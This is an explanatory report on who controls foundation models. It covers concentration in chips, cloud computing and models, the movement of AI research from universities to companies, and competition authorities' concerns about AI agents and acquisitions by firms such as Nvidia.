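# Who controls foundation models, and what academics, industry staff and the public think of private firms' influence over AI

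## What foundation models are and who can control them

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that companies and researchers use as the base for many products and tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are the best-known examples. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, and only a few companies do it, which has started an argument about whether private firms have too much say over AI. Several surveys have asked AI specialists and the public versions of this question. In these surveys, AI researchers at universities are more likely than those in companies to say that private firms have too much influence or cannot be trusted with AI. What these answers mean depends a good deal on what a company with a foundation model actually controls.

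### How developers make a model and offer it

The term "foundation model" comes from Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report from Stanford University. They defined it as any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and does little by itself until someone adapts it. One of their examples was GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A survey of the field, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), gives the same core features: broad data, adaptability, and training without human labels.

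Roughly, a developer trains a model without labels by collecting a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and having the model guess hidden words. The training program hides a word, as in "I like ___ sprouts" (an example from Bommasani and colleagues), compares the model's guess with the real word, adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely, and moves on to the next gap. Other models learn by predicting the next word. In both cases the text supplies the answers, so nobody has to label examples by hand, and the developer can keep adding data as long as data and computing power are available.

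This first stage, pretraining, yields a model that is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. In the next stage, post-training, the developer refines the model for particular tasks and shapes how it responds. Gains in ability increasingly came from techniques applied after the initial training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 30 people.

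The finished model reaches people in three main ways. A company can put it in an app, such as ChatGPT. It can also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms send requests to the model from their own software and pay by use. In both cases the model stays on computers that its developer owns or rents. Finally, a company can release an open-weight model by publishing its parameters, also called weights, so that others can download the model and run it themselves.

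Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, distinguish open-weight models from truly open-source ones, whose makers also disclose what is needed to study and rebuild them, including information about the training data. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 were of models with disclosed, available training data, compared with 39 percent in 2025. Users can therefore run and alter a typical open-weight model without knowing what data it was trained on.

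### What the controller of a model decides

Controlling a foundation model means making a series of choices, and the developer makes most of them before any customer sees the product.

A developer starts by choosing the training data. It can take text from the public web, license it from publishers, pay people to write it, reuse what its customers have typed, or generate it with another model. These choices affect which facts the model can supply and which languages it handles well. They also carry legal risk. Anthropic settled one lawsuit over its data, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion.

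In post-training, the developer also decides which requests the model should refuse, how it should handle contested subjects and whose instructions take priority when a user and a business customer want different things. A separate usage policy sets out what customers may do with the model. Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2021 that every product adapted from a foundation model inherits that model's defects, and by then nearly all the leading language systems derived from a handful of models. Products presumably inherit the developer's deliberate choices too, unless someone downstream trains them away.

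The next decision is whether to release the model, and if so when, to whom, and with what safeguards. In 2025, several companies concluded that before releasing their models, they had to reduce the risk of the models helping with biological weapons. The companies made these decisions themselves, informed by testing.

A start-up that builds its product on another company's API depends on a supplier that can raise the price, change the terms or the model, or close the account. An opinion article published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that new firms cannot compete in email or coding tools when the companies supplying their models sell competing products and can "pull the plug at will". The article calls for neutrality rules for model suppliers, but it does not establish how often suppliers cut off rivals. Open weights weaken this form of control more than any other, since a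 developer cannot switch off a copy that runs on somebody else's machines. The developer can still attach licence terms and decline to publish the next version.

Last, the controller decides what outsiders may inspect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 possible disclosures, from data sources to distribution terms. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and the big American developers scored in the middle. Companies disclosed least about training data, the computing power behind their models, and how people use the models after release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reports results on, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a good score reflects ability or memorization.

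The average had been 58 a year earlier. The fall may partly reflect changes to the index, because the team rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and looked up the information itself for six companies, several of them new to the index. But most companies scored in both years also fell, Meta by 29 points and Mistral by 37.

Concentration of control means that few organisations decide how to build the leading models, who may use them and on what terms.

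### Chips, clouds, models and products

A company can also have power over AI without training a model. In 2023 Alvaro Bedoya, then a commissioner of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that big technology companies owned or controlled most of the resources needed for dominance, from semiconductors and cloud computing to foundation models and the user interface. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group that co-hosted the event where he spoke, reported the speech.

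Foundation models depend on compute, the computing power that developers need to train and run them, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The largest designers of these chips are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million of its H100 chips, about 65.5 percent of the total for these five, according to a ranking on the data-graphics site Voronoi. Google followed with 976,000, AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei with 132,000. This unit converts every chip into H100s by its peak speed, so it is only a rough guide to useful work. These shares go out of date quickly. Josh You reported in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that shipments of Google's chips, known as TPUs, doubled between the second and third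 quarters of 2026 to reach 2 million H100-equivalents.

Most chips end up in the data centres of a few very large companies, most of which rent out computing power as a cloud service. According to Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, of which Amazon received 26 percent, Microsoft 19, Google 16, and Oracle and Alibaba 4 each. Much of that spending has nothing to do with AI. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips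 and computing power rented abroad, so it probably understates what Chinese developers can use.

Companies that own AI compute do not necessarily use it to build leading models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta together probably used less than half, with the rest going to other work.

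The third layer is the models. In the United States, the main developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which SpaceX bought in 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba are prominent in China, and Mistral in France. Sales have grown quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue in August 2026 at over $40 billion a year and cites a report of $65 billion for Anthropic. Their combined revenue was about $30 billion a year at the start of 2026. Market shares are harder to estimate because Google and Meta build their models inside much larger businesses.

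Consumer products make up the top layer. Some are chatbots that people choose to open, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Gemini. Others are older products with a model added, so people may use a foundation model without choosing to or even noticing. For example, Google's search engine already relied on a foundation model, BERT, in 2021.

The layers overlap. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, trains models and offers them to users through search and email. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from other companies. OpenAI gets it mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic gets it from Amazon and from Google, which is also a direct competitor.

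### Putting a number on concentration

Economists and competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. To compute it, take each firm's percentage share of a market, square it, and add up the squares. Suppose four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. The firm with 40 percent is four times the size of the smallest one but adds sixteen times as much to the index. The index reaches its maximum of 10,000 (100²) when a single firm holds the whole market, and it is close to zero when the market is split among many tiny firms.

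The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. As the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* illustrates, a market of five equal-sized firms is above that threshold (2,000) and a market of six is below it (1,667). If a merger would leave the HHI above 1,800 and raise it by more than 100 points, the authorities presume that the merger harms competition unless the companies show otherwise. A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares. In the example, merging the firms with 20 and 10 percent would add 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points and bring the HHI to 3,400.

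Chip shipments from the end of 2025 give an HHI of about 4,800, nearly all of it from Nvidia's share. Cloud market shares give an HHI of only about 1,360, which is below the threshold, even though three companies together hold 61 percent of the market. Neither figure is an official finding, and both depend on how the market is defined. An index limited to cloud computing for AI could well be higher.

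Another limitation for AI is that the index treats firms as separate rivals in one market, so it doesn't capture that Google both supplies Anthropic with compute and competes with it in models. It also doesn't measure who decides what a model will refuse to do. Researchers can apply the index to things other than sales, as Longpre and colleagues did with downloads of open models, but it still measures only how unevenly those things are divided.

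### Three claims that people run together

People who worry about concentration in AI tend to make three claims at once: that few firms sell the leading models, that few firms steer research, and that few firms hold political power through AI. Firms can steer research by influencing which problems scientists work on, which methods become standard and who can afford the big experiments. Their political power might include influence over the laws that are supposed to govern them or over what citizens read. The summary of *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, by the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopoly, combines the first and third concerns, warning that AI agents could concentrate "market and political power in a few companies".

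The three claims may well support one another, since money from sales pays for both research and lobbying, but they need different evidence. The first depends on revenue and market shares. The second depends on who builds the largest models (industry's role has grown), who funds academic work and whose models other researchers build on. The third requires evidence about lobbying, government contracts and the laws that result.

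A firm can have great influence over research or politics without a large share of the market. Google published BERT for anyone to download, and within about three years it was one of the few models from which nearly all advanced language systems were derived. Google shaped research in this way without selling a single copy. A firm with a small market share could also have great political influence if a government department came to depend on its model.

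Surveys measure opinions about these claims, so a majority of researchers saying that private firms have too much influence would not show that they do, although researchers are better placed than most people to notice influence on their own field. An answer about whether influence is "too much" combines an estimate of how much there is with a judgement about how much there ought to be. Two people could agree on every figure above and still answer differently if one of them thinks that large companies do this work better than anyone else would. Wording also matters, because a researcher asked about "influence" may be thinking of conference papers and funding, while a voter asked about "power" may be thinking of elections or electricity bills. Questions about confidence in AI companies measure something else, because someone can trust a dominant firm or distrust every firm in a crowded market.

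## How AI research and model-building moved from universities to companies

Companies built about one in ten of the largest AI models in 2010 and nearly all of them by 2021. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson traced this change in a 2023 study in the journal *Science*, which they summarized for policymakers in Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*. Many of the researchers later surveyed about private influence had lived through the shift.

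### What the 2023 study measured

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson looked separately at the inputs to AI research (computing power, data and skilled people) and its outputs (papers, large models and top scores on benchmarks). Benchmarks are standard tests that researchers use to compare models.

Model size can serve as a stand-in for computing power, since a model with more parameters generally takes more computing to train. Among models for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, those from industry were on average 29 times larger than those from universities in 2021. Academic demand for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most often used for AI, had grown 25-fold since 2013 on Canada's national computing platform, and in recent years the platform could meet only 20 percent of it. This shortage suggests that academics weren't building smaller models only because they preferred them.

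Their evidence on data was thinner. They noted that WhatsApp users sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020, which indicates how much data a large company's products generate, but not how much of it the company can use for training.

The share of new AI PhDs going into industry more than tripled between 2004 and 2020, according to the Computing Research Association's surveys of North American computer science departments. Life-science companies, by comparison, took 30 to 40 percent of new PhDs in their field over the same period. Companies also came to hire eight times as many AI faculty away from universities as they had in 2006.

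| Industry's share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs (US and Canada) | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at ten leading AI conferences, counting any with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| The largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Leading results on 20 benchmarks, alone or with a university | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

Some of these definitions raise industry's share by counting joint work as industry work. A paper with nine academic authors and one from Google counts as an industry paper, and a model that a company built with a university counts towards industry's share of the benchmarks. The figure for large models covers only the ten biggest each year, averaged over three years. Still, a rise from 11 to 96 percent is far too big to be explained by the counting method.

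### What has happened since

Nobody seems to have continued all four series, but there are partial updates. The best one for models is the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Of the 95 notable models it counts for 2025, companies built 87, companies and universities together built 5, and universities alone built 1. Epoch AI chose the models by judging their performance, citations or historical importance, so the list is not a ranking by size. The results still point the same way as the 2023 study, with universities now hardly ever producing a notable model on their own.

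Academia still produces most AI papers, with 68.1 percent of the total in 2024 compared with industry's 11.5 percent, according to Stanford HAI. Industry's share can't be compared with the older figure of 38 percent, which covers only leading conferences and counts every paper with at least one industry author. The most-cited papers are a better test of influence, and industry now produces fewer of them. It produced 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021, 19 in 2022 and 6 in 2024.

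Those 6 papers seem to have only company authors. Google contributed to 7 of the top 100 in 2024 and Microsoft to 5, so some of their papers must be counted in another category, presumably as joint work with universities. Companies may also now be publishing less of what they learn. They certainly share less about their models. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, compared with about half of those in 2020.

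Industry's share of new AI PhDs fell from a peak of 77 percent in 2022 to 65 percent in 2024, Stanford HAI reports from the same survey that the 2023 study used. The number going to companies barely changed (280 in 2022, 288 in 2024), while the number going into academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Industry's share fell because more people earned AI doctorates and nearly all of the extra graduates stayed in academia. Stanford HAI takes this as evidence against a "brain drain". It is decent evidence about new graduates, but it doesn't show whether universities are keeping their best-known researchers, whom companies compete for hardest.

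### Money, data and pay

Advanced AI has very high fixed costs. Before it has anything to sell, a developer has to pay for chips, memory, networking, buildings, electricity, cooling, engineers and many failed experiments. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which computing power makes better models possible, better models attract customers and developers, and the revenue pays for more computing power. Universities have no comparable cycle, because a brilliant paper may help win the next grant but doesn't pay for a data centre.

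Public funders spent far less on AI than the companies did. US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, and the European Union planned about $1.2 billion. Brookings notes that Google spent roughly $1.5 billion in 2019 on DeepMind, just one of its AI laboratories.

Corporate spending on AI has since grown greatly. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) puts the combined AI spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta in 2025 at $380 billion. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) projects that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will reach $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027.

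Academics, meanwhile, have very little computing power. In a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 17 million Nvidia H100s, and Google had about a quarter of that, or some 4 million. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* points out that most of Google's chips are its own design, so it doesn't have to wait for Nvidia's. Google needs many of its chips to serve customers, but a researcher there can still ask for thousands.

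The computing used to train notable models has been doubling roughly every five months, so the gap also widens when a university lab keeps the same hardware. After two years, or 4.8 doublings, the lab has fallen behind by a factor of about 28.

Both pay and computing power draw AI researchers from universities to companies. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago dates the start of this reorganization to when an academic sold a start-up from his university lab to Google and moved there with two of his graduate students. Salaries in the field have since become famously high. But a scientist who wants to work on large models has a reason to move even for the same salary, because companies have the equipment.

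### Why a university cannot rebuild a frontier model

A sceptic can repeat the experiment in many sciences, but this is close to impossible with a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time.

The obvious way for a professor to find out why a leading model gives biased answers about some group of people is to retrain it on different data and see whether the bias goes away. That requires the original data and the training code, which the developer has usually kept private. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their largest systems. The professor would also need enough computing hardware. Leading models train for more than 100 days, and xAI's Grok 3 drew more than 100 million watts during training.

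An open-weight model solves part of the problem, since the professor can download and inspect it. But a model with a trillion parameters, about the size of the largest that developers have reported in recent years, takes up 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. Four H100s have 80 gigabytes each, or 320 in all. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model needs 500 gigabytes and still doesn't fit. Training it takes several times more memory than running it.

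Many academics study smaller models instead. But some abilities and faults appear only in large models, and some faults get worse with size, so a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. Academics can also query a company's model through its API. This works well for finding faults. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed racial and gender bias in commercial face-recognition systems without building any of them. Querying works much less well for finding causes, and it makes researchers dependent on the company they are studying. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* sensibly argues that universities need only enough computing power to test companies' claims without relying on those companies.

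Careful work can make up for some missing hardware. Olmo 3.1 Think, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has 32 billion parameters, while xAI's Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many. Stanford HAI credits well-chosen training data for Olmo's "comparable results" on several benchmarks. "Comparable" may be generous, because a chart in the same report shows an Olmo 3 model scoring 78.1 percent on a 2025 mathematics exam and Grok 4 scoring 92.7 percent. The Olmo score is still impressive for a model of its size, but building the model took a well-funded institute with far more resources than a professor with four GPUs.

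### Who leaves, and what happens to their work

In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) tracked researchers' careers through the affiliations listed on their papers. From about 786,000 AI papers published between 2000 and 2020, they identified 60,701 researchers they could follow for at least five years. About 8 percent had moved from academia to industry. Some researchers moved the other way, but companies gained more researchers than they lost to academia. This net flow was strongest from the highest-ranked universities, and a quarter of the researchers who left a job at one of the top five went to industry.

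Researchers in deep learning, the data-intensive approach behind today's foundation models, were especially likely to move to industry. Estimates by Jurowetzki and colleagues imply that their chance of moving in any given year was about 76 percent higher than that of other academics of the same seniority, gender and field. The difference shrank to about 19 percent after the researchers also accounted for citations, output and professional connections. Companies seem to have mostly sought highly cited academics, many of whom worked on deep learning.

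Companies particularly want to hire highly cited researchers early in their careers. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, another version of Sanders and Schneier's essay, cites a model built on nearly seven million papers. The model estimated that a top-cited researcher with about five years' experience was 100 times as likely to join a company in the next year as one with ten years' experience and average citations. This compares an extreme group with an average one, so it exaggerates the typical difference.

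The effect of moving to a company on a person's research is harder to measure, because companies hire people who are already doing well, and simply comparing them with those who stay would be misleading. Jurowetzki and colleagues paired each person who left with a similar one who stayed, matching them on field, gender, publications and citations. They gave the person who stayed an imaginary moving date at the same point in their career, and compared how the two did before and after.

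On average, researchers who left ranked about 5 percentile points higher in yearly citations than their matches. When the team let the effect vary over time, they found an initial jump of 8 points that then shrank by about 0.7 points a year. At that rate, the benefit would disappear after roughly 11 years.

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) uses a different database and reports a more negative result, that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after they move to companies. But companies often recruit people just after their best work, and their next few papers would probably look less exciting wherever they went. Citations also track only published work. A scientist who spends three years improving a company's secret model may have enormous influence on AI but none on the literature. That would be a loss to public science, but it wouldn't mean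 the quality of the scientist's work had declined.

### Does company research narrow the field?

Companies have good reason to favour work that suits their data, chips and products. Brookings cites research by Joel Klinger and colleagues (2020), who found that private-sector researchers typically specialise in deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power, and so give less attention to other methods, AI's ethical and social effects, and applications in areas such as health care.

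In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) measured a paper's originality by which earlier works it cites together. A paper scores high if it draws on areas that are rarely combined, and low if it cites the usual set of references. In 2020 the median score was 2.8 times higher for all-academic teams than for all-industry teams. The difference held up after the researchers controlled for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige. Unusual combinations of references are an imperfect sign of new ideas, since an unoriginal paper can have them too. Industry teams were more likely to cite other industry teams, while academic teams cited both academic and industry work.

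Comparing university and company research may even understate companies' influence. If companies pull the whole field along with them, academics and company researchers will study similar things, and the comparison will show little difference. Deep learning went from a negligible share of AI papers in 2012 to about 30 percent in 2019. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that companies were ahead at first, but universities had largely caught up by the end of the period. They suggest that BERT, Google's freely available language model, drew attention and money away from leaner techniques.

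But academics may have taken up deep learning because it worked. A field also gets narrower when it drops weaker methods for a better one, and that isn't a loss. Cases in which a company has an interest in a study's findings are more troubling. According to Jurowetzki and colleagues, Gebru, who by then co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute with senior managers over a paper on the risks of large language models. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, and databases don't record the papers that researchers decide not to write.

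### What companies contribute

Liang and colleagues found that, among AI papers from 2015, those by all-industry teams were about 74 percent more likely than those by all-academic teams to be among the most-cited tenth five years later. Joint industry-academic teams did best in the raw figures, but their advantage vanished once the researchers controlled for team size and field. Companies also gave academics many of the tools they used every day. Early deep learning software came from universities, but most researchers went on to use Google's TensorFlow or Facebook's PyTorch.

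Liang and colleagues conclude that universities and companies complement each other, with universities producing most of the papers and the more unusual ideas, and companies producing the leading models and the work that others build on. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson doubt that this division of labour can be stable. In many fields universities do the basic research and companies apply it, but in AI the same work is often both basic and applied. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and companies put it to use almost at once. On this view, whoever controls the applied work also has a lot of influence over the basic science.

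Academics may need less computing power than the shift to companies suggests. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers using more computing tended to get more citations, but found no strong link between computing and whether the authors worked in academia or industry. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title for papers at leading conferences on language processing. However, both studies cover only papers that were written, so they miss the experiments that universities couldn't afford to run.

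### Public computing for academics

Governments have tried to close the gap by buying computing power for researchers to share. Canada has a national computing platform, and China has approved a national network that academics can use. In 2023, a US federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would offer researchers and students computing power, datasets and other tools. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024, partly with computing time that technology companies donated.

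The full proposal would cost about $430 million a year. At the rate of spending that Epoch AI projects for 2026, the largest cloud companies would spend its entire six-year budget in about 30 hours. The comparison isn't quite fair, because most of what the companies build will serve paying customers. The public programmes also don't have to match that spending. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson want academics to be able to audit companies' models and build some alternatives in the public interest, not to do a particular share of AI research. A few hundred million dollars a year would pay for a good deal of auditing, but it would not let many universities train a frontier model. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* also asks whether shared resources will reach the institutions that have the least.

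## Competition experts' warnings and the effect of open-weight models

Universities have largely stopped building frontier models, and the number of companies that build them may also shrink. A report on AI agents by the Open Markets Institute and an article by Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, both warned of this in November 2026. The main counter-argument is that anyone can now download a capable model for free, which should spread control more widely.

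### Two ways control could narrow

An AI agent is a program that uses a foundation model to answer questions and carry out tasks, such as booking a flight. According to George Colville's *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released agents for consumers since mid-2026. Colville, a co-author of the Open Markets report, thinks each company wants its agent to be the single place where people shop, book holidays, read the news and deal with government services.

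If one or two agents dominated, their owners could charge shops high commissions, favour advertisers in the answers, and use what they know about each customer to set individual prices. They would also influence which political news people see. In a competitive market, users who were treated badly could switch, so Colville's argument depends on whether they will be able to switch. He sees a real risk that they won't, mainly because many of these agents come from companies that already own the phones, browsers and email services people use.

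The second warning applies even if agents fail. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) argues that a crash like those in the American railroad industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Nineteenth-century investors paid for far more track than the traffic could support. After the panic of 1893, lines with roughly a quarter of the country's mileage went bankrupt, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined many of them into a few large systems, which left fewer people in control of the track.

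The comparison holds in one important respect. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from other companies and have to pay for it whether or not investors stay enthusiastic, while Google, Microsoft and Amazon can pay for AI with money from their other businesses. If funding ran out, the obvious buyers for a struggling developer would be its own suppliers. American merger law would make such a purchase harder to stop, because authorities may allow a merger they would otherwise oppose if the company being bought is about to fail.

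A crash could also help newcomers by making chips and data centres cheap, as the telecoms crash of 2001 did with fibre-optic cable. The benefit would probably be smaller, though, because AI chips go out of date in a few years, while cable lasts for decades.

### The cost of serving users

Much of the best evidence on AI agents comes from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, which studied them for six months in 2026. According to its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 percent of the global market in May 2026. Even if each had an equal share of 28 percent, the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) would be at least 2,352 (3 × 28²), well above the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market, and an unequal split would make it higher. The 84 percent figure comes from the data company Sensor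 Tower. The authority's press release on the opinion, *AI agents*, describes the leaders' position in terms of users, so their shares of revenue could be quite different.

The authority found that starting an agent business is easier than training a foundation model, since a new firm can rent a model through an API or use an open-weight one. Growing the business is much harder, partly because every task uses computing power. Running models, known as inference, now costs substantially more than training them.

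PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* reports the opinion's estimate that a complex task by an agent cost $1.20 on average in 2026, compared with 4 cents for a single chatbot response in 2023. These are different products, so the figures don't measure a price rise, but they do mean that offering a free agent costs far more than offering a free chatbot.

Training and inference costs favour large firms in different ways. Training is mostly a fixed cost, so the company with the most users pays the least per user. Inference costs rise with use, and a company with ten times as many users may well pay nearly ten times as much. The largest companies have an advantage here because they own chips and data centres, so they don't pay a cloud provider's profit margin, and because they can afford to lose money on free users for longer.

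### Companies that supply their competitors

Gail Slater, former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, worries about a large cloud company giving its own AI products better prices or better access to computing power. She says AI could bring "nearly every classic antitrust issue into a single ecosystem" (quoted in Anda Bologa, *AI Antitrust*, Center for European Policy Analysis, 2026).

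Model developers that compete with their own API customers have a similar conflict of interest. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a Vanderbilt University report, recommends a neutrality rule for them like the one first proposed for broadband providers.

Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem*, argue that even when European AI companies do well, much of the value goes to American AI developers and ultimately to the largest cloud companies. These cloud companies are both Europe's suppliers and its competitors. Kaltheuner and Saari therefore doubt that subsidies for European start-ups will make Europe independent, since the start-ups buy computing power from the same few firms, which sometimes acquire them.

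There is good evidence that these conflicts of interest exist, but less evidence that companies have abused them. The most specific allegation concerns Nvidia. According to 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese account of a Reuters report, US officials are looking into whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a chip start-up. The US Federal Trade Commission is also reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses designs for many processors and now competes with some of its customers in data-centre chips. Neither inquiry has produced public findings.

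### Default placement in existing products

Many people will first encounter an AI agent inside a product they already use. Microsoft puts Copilot in its Office software, Google puts Gemini in Android phones, and Meta puts Meta AI in WhatsApp. Colville counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products linked to their maker's assistant. Some of these products share data with the assistant, and others steer users towards it. A start-up has to persuade people to install something new, which the French authority found is expensive.

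WhatsApp is the clearest case of a company using such a product against rivals. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced a policy that barred other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that businesses use to connect to WhatsApp, leaving only Meta AI. The European Commission opened an investigation in December. In March 2026 Meta let the rivals back in for a fee, which the Commission considered so high that it had the same effect as the ban.

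On 9 June 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days and keep it until the investigation ends (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The Commission had used this emergency power only once before under its current rules, in 2019. It has found only "at first sight" that Meta broke the law, and the main investigation continues.

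So far, though, default placement hasn't decided which companies lead. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in March 2026, although OpenAI has no phone operating system or office suite to promote it. Anthropic has neither, yet it is among the top three, while Microsoft and Meta are not. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research group, describes the rapid release of new models and the race for the best performance as signs of intense rivalry in a white paper, which is a fair reading of the record up to mid-2026.

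Competition may work differently for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot can answer a question about history without the user's data, but an agent that arranges a meeting needs access to the user's calendar and email, which are often on Google or Microsoft services. Those companies could make access easy for their own agents and harder for competitors' agents.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets special obligations for the largest digital platforms, might prevent this. *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI*, by the European regulation think tank CERRE, finds the DMA "surprisingly well-suited" to protecting rival agents from the companies that control phone operating systems. The act already covers default settings, the right to uninstall software, and rivals' access to system features. CERRE sees a longer-term danger in agents that themselves become powerful enough to steer what people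 buy.

### Personal data and the cost of switching

An agent that has handled someone's shopping and travel for a year has stored a lot of information about their preferences, which a new agent would lack. The French authority argues that these histories will make it hard to switch agents, and wants users to be able to take their data to a new one. Large companies also have data from search engines and other services that competitors can't reasonably copy, though the authority thinks this matters less for specialised agents.

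The evidence for this mechanism is the weakest of all. It comes mostly from reasoning about how agents work and from the roughly 40 responses to the authority's consultation, and it doesn't show how many users tried to leave an agent and gave up. Many people can keep two free assistants and compare them. The issue still has economic consequences because, as the OECD points out, forecasts that AI will raise productivity assume that users can easily switch to better tools.

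The authority found firmer evidence that users cannot easily tell what shapes an agent's answers. In May 2026 it put 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through their APIs. At the product-finding stage, ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 87.4 percent of questions but cited it in 1.0 percent of answers. The authority stresses that the test is illustrative and not statistically significant. The test does not show bias towards any seller, but customers would have trouble noticing if a company started to favour its business partners.

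That could soon matter a good deal to online shops. The authority says AI agents account for under 5 percent of their traffic now and could account for 20 to 25 percent by 2030.

### Nvidia's purchases

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion. The price was 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of about $150 million. Fortune (2026) concludes that Nvidia was paying mainly for the site's central position in open-source AI. The site has more than 18 million users and hosts over 3 million models.

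The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep working with other companies' chips and cloud services, and expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

The Justice Department's wider investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. It also covers Run:ai, whose software makes AI chips run more efficiently, and SchedMD, whose software schedules work on supercomputers. Nvidia bought both companies, but with Groq it instead licensed the technology and hired engineers, including the founder. Officials are examining whether Nvidia chose this arrangement to avoid a merger review, according to *The Justice Department is investigating whether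 Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026). A government investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing, and many end without a lawsuit.

Standard merger-control tools are poorly suited to these deals. Nvidia sells chips and Hugging Face distributes models, so combining them would barely change concentration in either market, as measured by the HHI. The concern is that Nvidia could use one business to protect the other, for example by making models on Hugging Face run best on its own chips.

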